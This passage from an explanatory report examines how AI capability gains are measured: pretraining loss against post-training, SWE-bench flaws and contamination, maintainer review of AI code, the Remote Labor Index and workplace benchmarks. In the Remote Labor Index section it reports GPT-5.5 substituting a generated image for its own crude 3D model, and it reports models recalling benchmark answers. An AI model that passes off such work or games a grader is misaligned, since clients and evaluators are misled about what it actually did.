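METR's November 2026 update offers a small example closer to those skills. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. On a graded scale, however, METR placed newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The yes-or-no question about usefulness would not have shown that improvement. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.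 Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Has judgment improved as fast?

Anthropic is more optimistic about these skills than Greenblatt is. It wrote in a June 2026 article that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve so far, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended problems. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

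Open-ended tasks aren't always hard to check, though. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the one responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The task was open-ended, but Claude could easily check whether a job still crashed. The rising success rate may therefore be better evidence that models are improving at handling vague instructions than that they are improving at work without a clear test.

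Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to a test of pure judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models each session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The company's best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

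That is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that models had better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. The judge was also a version of Claude and may have preferred suggestions like its own. The gain is also hard to compare with progress on checkable work. The rate of better next steps rose by 13 points in about the same period as the 50-point rise on open-ended coding, but a point on each test may not represent the same amount of progress.

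The difference is clearer when Anthropic gives Claude a research task with a score. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to make a small training program run faster without breaking it. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In a larger project, teams of agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the measured performance gap, compared with about 23% for two researchers in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

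In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that results like these distort the picture of overall progress because evaluators favor tasks that a machine can mark as a success or failure. He reports that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark trends would predict. He is comparing measured growth with an extrapolated trend, and over only four months. But his result points in the same direction as Greenblatt's, and a longer series of such measurements would show whether the gap between clean and messy work is widening or only persisting.

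## How much of the gain comes from environments rather than other inputs?

Models may have improved fastest at easily checked work because developers built environments for it, but in the same years developers also used more compute, pretrained on better text, changed their training algorithms and let models reason for longer before answering. A 2026 model differs from a 2024 one in all these ways, so comparing their scores can't show how much the environments contributed.

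The inputs can also depend on each other, in which case there is no single correct share for each. Suppose a lab tried every combination of an old and a new pretrained model with old and new environments, and got these scores on a capability index:

| | Old environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Old pretrained model | 130 | 132 |
| New pretrained model | 138 | 150 |

The total gain is 20 points. The new environments add 2 points to the old model and 12 to the new one, so they account for 10% of the gain if the lab upgrades the environments first and 60% if it upgrades the model first. In RL, the gain from environments is likely to depend on the model in this way, because a model that never produces a correct pivot table learns almost nothing from trying.

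The effects of algorithms and tasks also depend on each other. In *To Critic or Not to Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) of the data company Scale AI used more than 1,200 training runs to compare GRPO with PPO, an older method that needs a second network. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. With longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed more attempts per update to catch up. A lab that replaces short tasks with long ones may therefore also change which algorithm works best.

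### Gains on an unchanged pretrained model

OpenAI's models come close to an experiment with pretraining held fixed. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the pretrained model behind GPT-4o. On their account, 18 months of gains came entirely from post-training, meaning everything done to a model after pretraining, including RL.

Later data support much of this. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. A lower loss is better, and RL doesn't affect it. Anthropic then compared these losses with scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

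| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model with clearly better pretraining, scored only 10 points higher. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size.

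This is strong evidence that post-training mattered, but post-training includes much more than environments. o3 also had more RL than GPT-4o, and it reasons at length before answering. o1 accounts for 15.5 of the 22 points, and OpenAI trained it on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, which probably required few simulated workplaces. The gain shows how much a model can learn from good graders, but it is little evidence of the value of a simulated workplace such as a $300,000 copy of Slack.

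Other labs relied less on post-training. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably under 5% of its pretraining compute, and they credit pretraining with significant gains at Google, Anthropic and xAI. Their one claim about environments in particular is that access to them played a huge part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they don't compare those models with versions trained without the purchased environments.

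### An estimate from open models

Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve when pretraining quality stays the same. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured how well the pretrained version of each one predicted text written after its training data ended, then fitted the equation

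index score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The coefficient *c*, the yearly gain among models with equally good pretraining, was 6.9 points. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress (margin of error 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss.

The 52% includes everything that improved over time without lowering the loss, so it covers RL algorithms, RL compute, longer reasoning and better fine-tuning examples as well as environments. Some of it may come from pretraining, since text chosen to resemble benchmark questions could raise scores without improving the prediction of ordinary web pages. All 19 models were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the initial jump that came with o1. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

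If environments improved only post-training, 52% would be a rough ceiling on their share of the gain in these models. But Kourabi and Patel report that labs save records of what models did in environments and use them in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL. Good environments can therefore improve the next pretrained model. If the developer counts mid-training as part of pretraining, a calculation like Ivanov's would credit that gain to pretraining.

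### Returns to RL compute

Some of the gain from RL may have been a one-time effect of using more compute for it. A LessWrong post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, suggests that METR's trend sped up because RL compute was rapidly catching up with pretraining compute. A lab that uses 5% as much compute for RL as for pretraining can increase its RL compute 20-fold before the two are equal. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute unless the lab cuts pretraining. The post estimates that if the speed-up ended there, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

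A lab whose RL compute grew slowly would need new tasks less urgently, which weakens Mechanize's case for a severe shortage of tasks. But it would have more reason to improve the tasks it has, because it could no longer get large gains by running more attempts. The argument also leaves out better algorithms, which could get more from the same compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a calculation that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. This figure combines the gains from RL with those from longer reasoning.

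### Better text or better algorithms?

Researchers have made more progress in separating data from algorithms in pretraining. Forecasters often measure how much compute a model used and call the rest of the improvement "algorithmic progress". The researcher Beren Millidge thinks much of that remainder comes from better data, and Epoch AI finds his argument plausible. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on data, including environments.

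One of Millidge's examples is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba. It has nearly the same design and training set-up as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the improvement almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to what benchmarks test. Epoch AI isn't fully convinced that data explains so much, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress.

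A September 2026 experiment separated the effects of training text and model recipes at a small scale. The researchers took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because losses on different text collections aren't comparable. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Compute efficiency therefore improved about 1.51-fold per year from text and 1.24-fold per year from recipes.

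In one part of the experiment, the researchers tried all 49 combinations of recipe and text at the same compute budget. The sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and a fixed effect for the text explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the effect of a recipe depended only slightly on the text it was used with. The effect of an environment probably depends more on the pretrained model.

The experiment tested only pretraining, with no environments or RL. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, while a frontier run may use millions of times as many. Careful data filtering probably helps small models more, because they have less capacity to waste on useless text. Many improvements to training recipes also keep very large runs from failing, and small runs can't measure that benefit.

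Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, seem at first to contradict this result. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed modern features from a small model, efficiency fell by less than a factor of ten in total. They then compared models of several sizes to see whether some improvements grow with compute.

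The Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest loss, and 29 times less to reach a better one. If this trend is extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, an early Transformer's advantage would be 352-fold. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by better balancing model size against the amount of training text. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

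The two studies are compatible because they cover different changes. The 2026 experiment started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and used the best balance of model size and text for every combination. It therefore left out both large improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found. They ran no experiments on datasets, and their total relies on a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, which Epoch AI considers a serious weakness.

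Environments supply the data for RL, so if text mattered more than recipes in recent pretraining, environments might matter more than algorithms in RL. This is only an analogy, and nobody has tested it at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues' result also suggests caution about small experiments. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in one with 100,000 times the compute. The benefit of varied environments could also grow with scale, in which case He and colleagues' tests on small models would understate it. Or large models may have already learned most of the useful habits, in which case the tests would overstate it.

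### Faster pretraining progress in 2026

Better pretraining is now a serious alternative to environments as an explanation for the newest gains. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) analyses 13 of the OpenAI models in Pachocki's data, using OpenAI's measurements of their loss on held-out code from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. Better pretrained models could therefore account for much of OpenAI's progress in 2026, but they can't explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

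Claude's loss has also fallen faster, though the speedup was smaller. 机器之心 reports that it fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 by February 2025, a rate of about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, counting an unreleased internal model, a rate of about 0.043 a year. The two companies use different data and units, so only the change of pace within each company is meaningful.

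A faster fall in loss doesn't bring an equal speed-up in capability. METR found no comparable acceleration in OpenAI's index scores. Claude's recent index scores also rose partly independently of its loss. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, its score rose by 4.7 points while its loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, its score rose by 4.8 points while its loss fell to 0.237. Post-training therefore probably still mattered a good deal in 2026, at least at Anthropic.

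More training compute seems unlikely to be the main cause of the gain. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says algorithmic progress has outpaced the growth in compute. If Millidge is right, some of that progress comes from better data. But labs also use a lot of compute outside the final training run to test ideas and generate synthetic data, so compute may have contributed indirectly.

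The sevenfold figure is open to doubt. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its held-out data is small. Recent models also train on more code, which could exaggerate their improvement on a test made of code. Ivanov's result with open models is some evidence against this last objection, because it hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code.

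Even if the figure is right, it may reflect a recovery at one company. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it succeeded, the gains from two years of ordinary research could have shown up within a few months. This fits Kourabi and Patel's report that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems by January. A recovery at OpenAI doesn't explain why Claude's loss also fell faster, but that change was much smaller.

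In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's index scores each sped up once, to about twice the earlier rate, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. The blogger asks whether the explanation is simply the arrival of large-scale RL, which would have reached Anthropic later.

If so, Anthropic's recent speed-up owes less to AI helping with research than METR thinks. Pretraining losses for the Claude models released around the break would help test this, because a speed-up that began without a faster fall in loss would point towards post-training. Outsiders can't check much else, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence to avoid speeding up other developers.

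### An experiment that crosses the inputs

A lab could separate these causes with the same method as the 2026 pretraining experiment, by training models with every combination of old and new inputs. With two pretrained models, two collections of environments, two RL algorithms and two RL compute budgets, this would take 16 runs. Eight runs would use the new environments and eight the old ones, and the difference in average performance between the two groups would be the average effect of the environments. Comparing that difference for the old and new pretrained models would show whether better pretraining makes environments more valuable.

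The lab would need to set the same limit on reasoning for every finished model during testing, or the effect of longer answers could be mistaken for the effect of better training. It would also have to tune the settings for each combination separately. Wei and colleagues found that the better algorithm depends on the number of attempts per update, so shared settings could make one algorithm look worse than it is.

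Difficulty would be harder to control. A pretrained model from 2024 might fail nearly every task in a 2026 collection and so learn almost nothing from it. That result would be correct for the 2024 model, but averaging it with the other model's result would make the new environments look poor. The lab could report results for the two pretrained models separately and include some tasks in the new collection that both models sometimes pass.

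Sixteen runs at full size would be very expensive. A lab could instead do all sixteen at each of three smaller sizes and check whether the benefit of the new environments grows or shrinks as the models get larger. Using only one small size would be cheaper still, but it could miss gains that appear mainly in larger models, as it would have missed most of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

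## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Knowing what caused a gain in scores is useful only if the scores reflect something people want done. Scores can rise faster than usefulness if the model saw the answers in training (contamination), or if its developer trained it on tasks so similar to the test that it improved more on the test than on other work. This can also happen if the grader checks only part of what makes work good. For example, a program that compares the totals in a pivot table can't measure whether the sales director will understand the layout.

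The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has had all of these problems, and researchers have studied it more closely than most.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each task is based on a bug report or request that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the change that resolved it, but doesn't see the tests used to grade its solution. Many of the tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks. It published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

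At the start of 2025, the best models solved 40% to 52% of the tasks. A year later the record was 80.9%, but progress had slowed, with a rise of only six points in six months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which expresses scores as a share of human performance, reports a rise from about 60% in 2024 to almost 100% in 2025.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that models' remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified were often due to flaws in the benchmark, and that it would stop reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example,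 one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task never mentioned.

About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. If they can't be passed without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it is 83.6%, and the record was already close to that.

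Some models had information about the tasks beyond what they were given. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

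This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores. The record rose by six points, or 30 tasks, which is about the number of near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. Better recall of the answers could therefore account for much of the rise, though earlier models may have remembered some of them too. Contamination can't plausibly explain most of the much larger earlier gains.

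### Would maintainers accept the code?

Even a fair test checks less than a programmer would. In a March 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks from the projects they worked on, which were scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 tasks and five models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.

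The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model that had 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this correction, acceptance rates were still on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

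The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so the true figure could easily be from about 55% to 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the gap would be between 16 and 30 points, so there would still be a gap whatever the exact correction.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Because the tests don't measure code quality, benchmark scores can exaggerate progress or miss it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of tasks that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but acceptance barely changed because many of the new passes were badly written. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, only three more tasks passed, and the main improvement was in code quality.

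It is less clear whether the gap between acceptance and the automatic score is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when only record-setting models are included, and in scikit-learn the gap narrowed.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. However, the maintainers didn't count missing tests against the models, though they would normally require tests. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown. The gap makes it less surprising that, in an earlier METR study, experienced open-source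 developers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, when models could already solve around half of the benchmark.

### The replacement lasted less than a year

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

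Some of these flaws can raise scores. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers considered the main problem to be tests that check so little that an unfinished solution passes. Roughly a quarter of the benchmark has other flaws, which should mostly cause good solutions to fail. Yet the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it must have passed some of these as well, by guessing the unstated requirements or by remembering them. OpenAI found less contamination than in the older benchmark, and no model could recite a complete solution.

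Both benchmarks took their tasks from the history of real software projects. The projects' programmers wrote the tests for one particular solution, often after a long discussion that the task doesn't include. OpenAI now favors tasks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, which costs more but avoids this mismatch between the tests and the task.

Benchmarks in other subjects also contain invalid questions. The *AI Index Report* gives invalid-question rates from 2% on a set of mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test that DeepSeek used. Its chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that are invalid. The rates for whole benchmarks are therefore probably lower.

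### Practicing on the same kind of task

Even without contamination, a developer can raise a benchmark score more than general ability by training on similar tasks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, the model gets a program's documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. This is almost exactly the replication training that Mechanize proposed. If labs followed that advice, high scores on MirrorCode would partly reflect practice at this one kind of task.

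Models completed many of the early MirrorCode tasks before the benchmark was released. The hardest one they had clearly solved by then was recreating a text-formatting program whose original has about 16,000 lines of code. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who led the work, guessed on an Epoch AI podcast that this would take an unaided person several weeks. The ability is valuable to anyone who needs precisely specified software, but it is weak evidence of how well models would do jobs in which nobody has written the specification.

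Outsiders can rarely tell whether a higher score reflects broad improvement or training on similar tasks. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, suggested keeping two very different tests secret, such as one on dull office work and one on video games, and checking whether scores on both rise together. But he pointed out that a lab might have bought an environment that resembles one of them.

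Existing capability benchmarks tend to rank models alike. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two reasoning tests often ranked the models no more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did, which is not what we would expect if reasoning and knowledge tests measured different things. This fits the idea that one general ability lies behind most scores, which would help gains carry over to real work. The rankings could also be similar because the tests share a format. In some cases, benchmarks with the same answer format and scoring method agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject. Desai and colleagues left out tasks that have several turns or need human graders, so their result is only weak evidence about agents doing long pieces of work.

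### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on freelance work that somebody paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as 3D design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and were worth about $600 on average, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human graders then decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

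| Agent or model | Projects completed to that standard | Out of 240, about |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure, 41.3%, comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so one model was far ahead of the rest. With 240 projects, chance could move the 41.3% by about six points in either direction, much less than the rise.

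Some of the rise came from better software around the models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used a stronger set-up than earlier ones. Each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized its work until the work was good enough or the budget ran out. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had the same set-up, except that Fable 5 could spend $150 per project instead of $50 because its tokens cost more. The near-doubling between those two is therefore stronger evidence that the model itself improved than the comparison with 2025 is.

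The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human graders with an AI agent that opens the files and inspects them. It calibrated the agent to match people's acceptance rate on older models, about 3%. But the agent accepted far more of the newer models' projects than people did, 17.9% compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A grader could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, and agents are still poor at operating such programs.

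The automatic judge ranked the models in nearly the right order. In METR's maintainer review and the ImageNet replication, higher scores also generally went with better results on the stricter test, though the scores were too high. Benchmarks seem more reliable for ranking two models than for estimating what share of real work either can do.

The RLI results also limit how far METR's time horizon applies to freelance work. The time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but on RLI, models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased. Models fail at transcribing music, which takes a skilled person little time, but finish in minutes some programming and digital art projects that would take a person hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon on software may therefore do no better on a two-hour freelance job than on a 20-hour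 one.

### From commissions to workdays

Unlike a freelance project with a brief and a clear end, office work often involves other people, who may disagree. *CoworkerBench* (2026) simulates a day on which a financial analyst owes the finance chief a board presentation by 16:00. The marketing chief insists that the $1,840 cost of gaining each customer is wrong and wants it changed before 10:00, but the colleague who knows how the company calculates it is in a meeting until 11:00. The figure is correct, but it includes more kinds of cost than the marketing chief has in mind. A capable agent has to resist pressure from someone senior until it can check how the figure was calculated.

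ORGWorld, a benchmark from December 2026, simulates full workdays in 56 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 solves 69.6%, while 13 of the 18 tested models stay below 20%. Scoring whole days exaggerates differences between models because a single bad decision can spoil a day. If success required 20 correct decisions in a row, a model that made each one correctly 98.2% of the time would succeed 69.6% of the time, and one that did so 92.3% of the time would succeed 20% of the time. The weaker models may therefore be closer to being useful than their scores suggest, at least with someone to correct them.

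The top score is impressive because Anthropic is unlikely to have tuned Fable 5.2 to ORGWorld, which came out a month after the model. But Anthropic may have trained the model in similar simulated companies. ORGWorld's colleagues also follow prewritten scripts. They can withhold information until 11:00, but they won't lose patience with an agent that asks the same question five times, or remember the repeated questions a month later.

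Many simulated companies also have no history. *WorkWorlds* (2026) notes that in several earlier benchmarks, every task starts from a fresh copy of the company, which contains only the files that the tasks need. Real employees have to find the right file among years of irrelevant ones, and different employees can have access to different information. An agent that does well in these simulations might do much worse in a company with years of accumulated files.

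Everyday tasks can still be hard for AI systems to get completely right. *EverydayBench* (2026) has 77 tasks, such as looking something up, comparing options or making a plan. To pass, a result needs at least 85% of the total points and a minimum score on every part of the rubric. The best systems, which used Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, passed 54.55% of tasks, and the pass rate across all 23 systems was 32.3%. Average quality was often high, but a travel plan that is 95% right may be worthless if the departure date is wrong, so an average score can overstate how much work a model saves.

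GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Experts in each field wrote the tasks, and trained reviewers judge the results. By May 2026, Burnham considered it close to saturated. The GDPval-AA ratings used to test *WorkFactory*'s students have no maximum, so they can keep rising even after nearly every result is acceptable. However, they depend on a judging model that may make the same mistakes as the one the Center for AI Safety tried.

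GDPval's tasks don't support the link to economic output that its name implies. The model gets all the documents it needs and usually has to produce one file. Burnham thinks that saturation of the benchmark shows models can take over self-contained assignments like these, up to perhaps a day's work. He cites a colleague who compares them to fixing single bugs, which models learned to do well without replacing software engineers. A high score may therefore mean that professionals delegate more of their work, but someone still has to decide what to delegate and check the results.

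In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. One small research group's needs aren't typical, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close the models came. The contrast with RLI is still informative, because Fable 5.2 could satisfy a client on two in five freelance projects there but could not do the job of a staff member who knows what Epoch wants.

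### Is it only test-taking?

The progress on RLI is hard to explain as skill at taking tests. A model can't recite a finished animation set to a client's recording from memory, as it can a four-line bug fix. People graded the work, so a trick that fools a simple program would usually fail. The projects also cover many fields in which labs have no cheap and accurate grader to train with. The coding evidence supports the same conclusion, because maintainers accepted more changes from newer models than from older ones, though fewer than passed the tests.

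Still, RLI is now a target for AI labs, because Anthropic reports RLI scores when launching a model and other labs will want to beat them. They can buy copies of design programs, hire freelancers to write similar projects and train a judging model to imitate the human graders. Much of what a model learned that way would be useful to people who need 3D models or animations, but the score would become a worse guide to how well the model does work that the benchmark leaves out.

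Human graders can be too lenient as well. On RLI, they see the brief, the freelancer's work and the AI's work, and judge whether a client would be satisfied. When most AI work was obviously bad, graders could judge it at a glance. Burnham expects this to get harder as the work improves. A real client might discover only weeks later that a ring can't be made from the 3D design or that a floor plan is 10 centimeters off. A rising score could therefore include a growing share of work that only looks right.

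All these benchmarks also need an outcome that somebody can grade soon after the work is done. That excludes much of what makes an employee valuable, such as noticing that a project isn't worth doing or keeping a difficult customer for years. Adamczewski says that if someone had told him in 2020 how well models would do on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, he would have expected much larger economic effects than followed. He suspects that benchmarks will keep leaving out something important about long, messy work, even as they become more realistic.

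### Are good benchmarks running out?

Benchmark makers can replace a worn-out test with a harder one, but some researchers think this is becoming too difficult. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that models are using up the available benchmarks and that few people are able to write new ones. In their model, the score a system gets is

score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ *B*

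where *B* is the validity of the benchmark. Contamination can add bias. As *B* falls, random noise matters more, so if validity halves, the noise in the score doubles.

A benchmark's validity is the sum of what its questions contribute. A question contributes most when its difficulty matches the ability of the best models, and less the more those models have been exposed to it. The S-shaped curve used for the Epoch Capabilities Index gives an idea of how fast a question loses value. The information in a pass-or-fail question is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model passes, so a question the model passes 95% of the time carries only about a fifth as much information as one it passes half the time. Training tasks lose value for much the same reason.

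Esposito and Zhang assume that harder questions need rarer experts, so the cost of each new question rises ever faster as models improve. The ideal question writer knows a field deeply, understands how AI models fail and can design a fair test. A hundred less expert writers can't replace this person, because they mostly produce questions that models can already answer. Private companies will also spend too little on benchmarks, because others share the benefits. A company that captures a fifth of the benefit will stop investing when another dollar would still bring society five dollars in benefits.

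Their evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. The premium over a professional's normal pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. That fits their argument, but it shows only that harder work pays better at one moment, not that costs are accelerating or that money can't attract enough experts. Many of the tasks were also training work, and micro1 benefits if people believe its experts are scarce.

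Hard questions do not seem to need elite authors. RLI uses ordinary freelance jobs, and the best agent initially failed 97.5% of them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a test that staff made at a retreat by laying out the pieces of some IKEA furniture. The test asked models which step of the manual first used each piece. Top models scored around 40%, while a person could do it in well under half an hour.

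Epoch AI's article agrees that one familiar kind of benchmark no longer works, namely plain-text questions that are easy to grade and take a human expert a few hours. It recommends giving up at least one of those features. Benchmark makers can use pictures, much longer tasks, or unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check, so that nobody has to know the answer beforehand. They can also enter AI work in contests and journals where people already judge each other's work, as Google did at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models also help with benchmark work. Adamczewski guessed that AI doubled his speed, and OpenAI's agents found most of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

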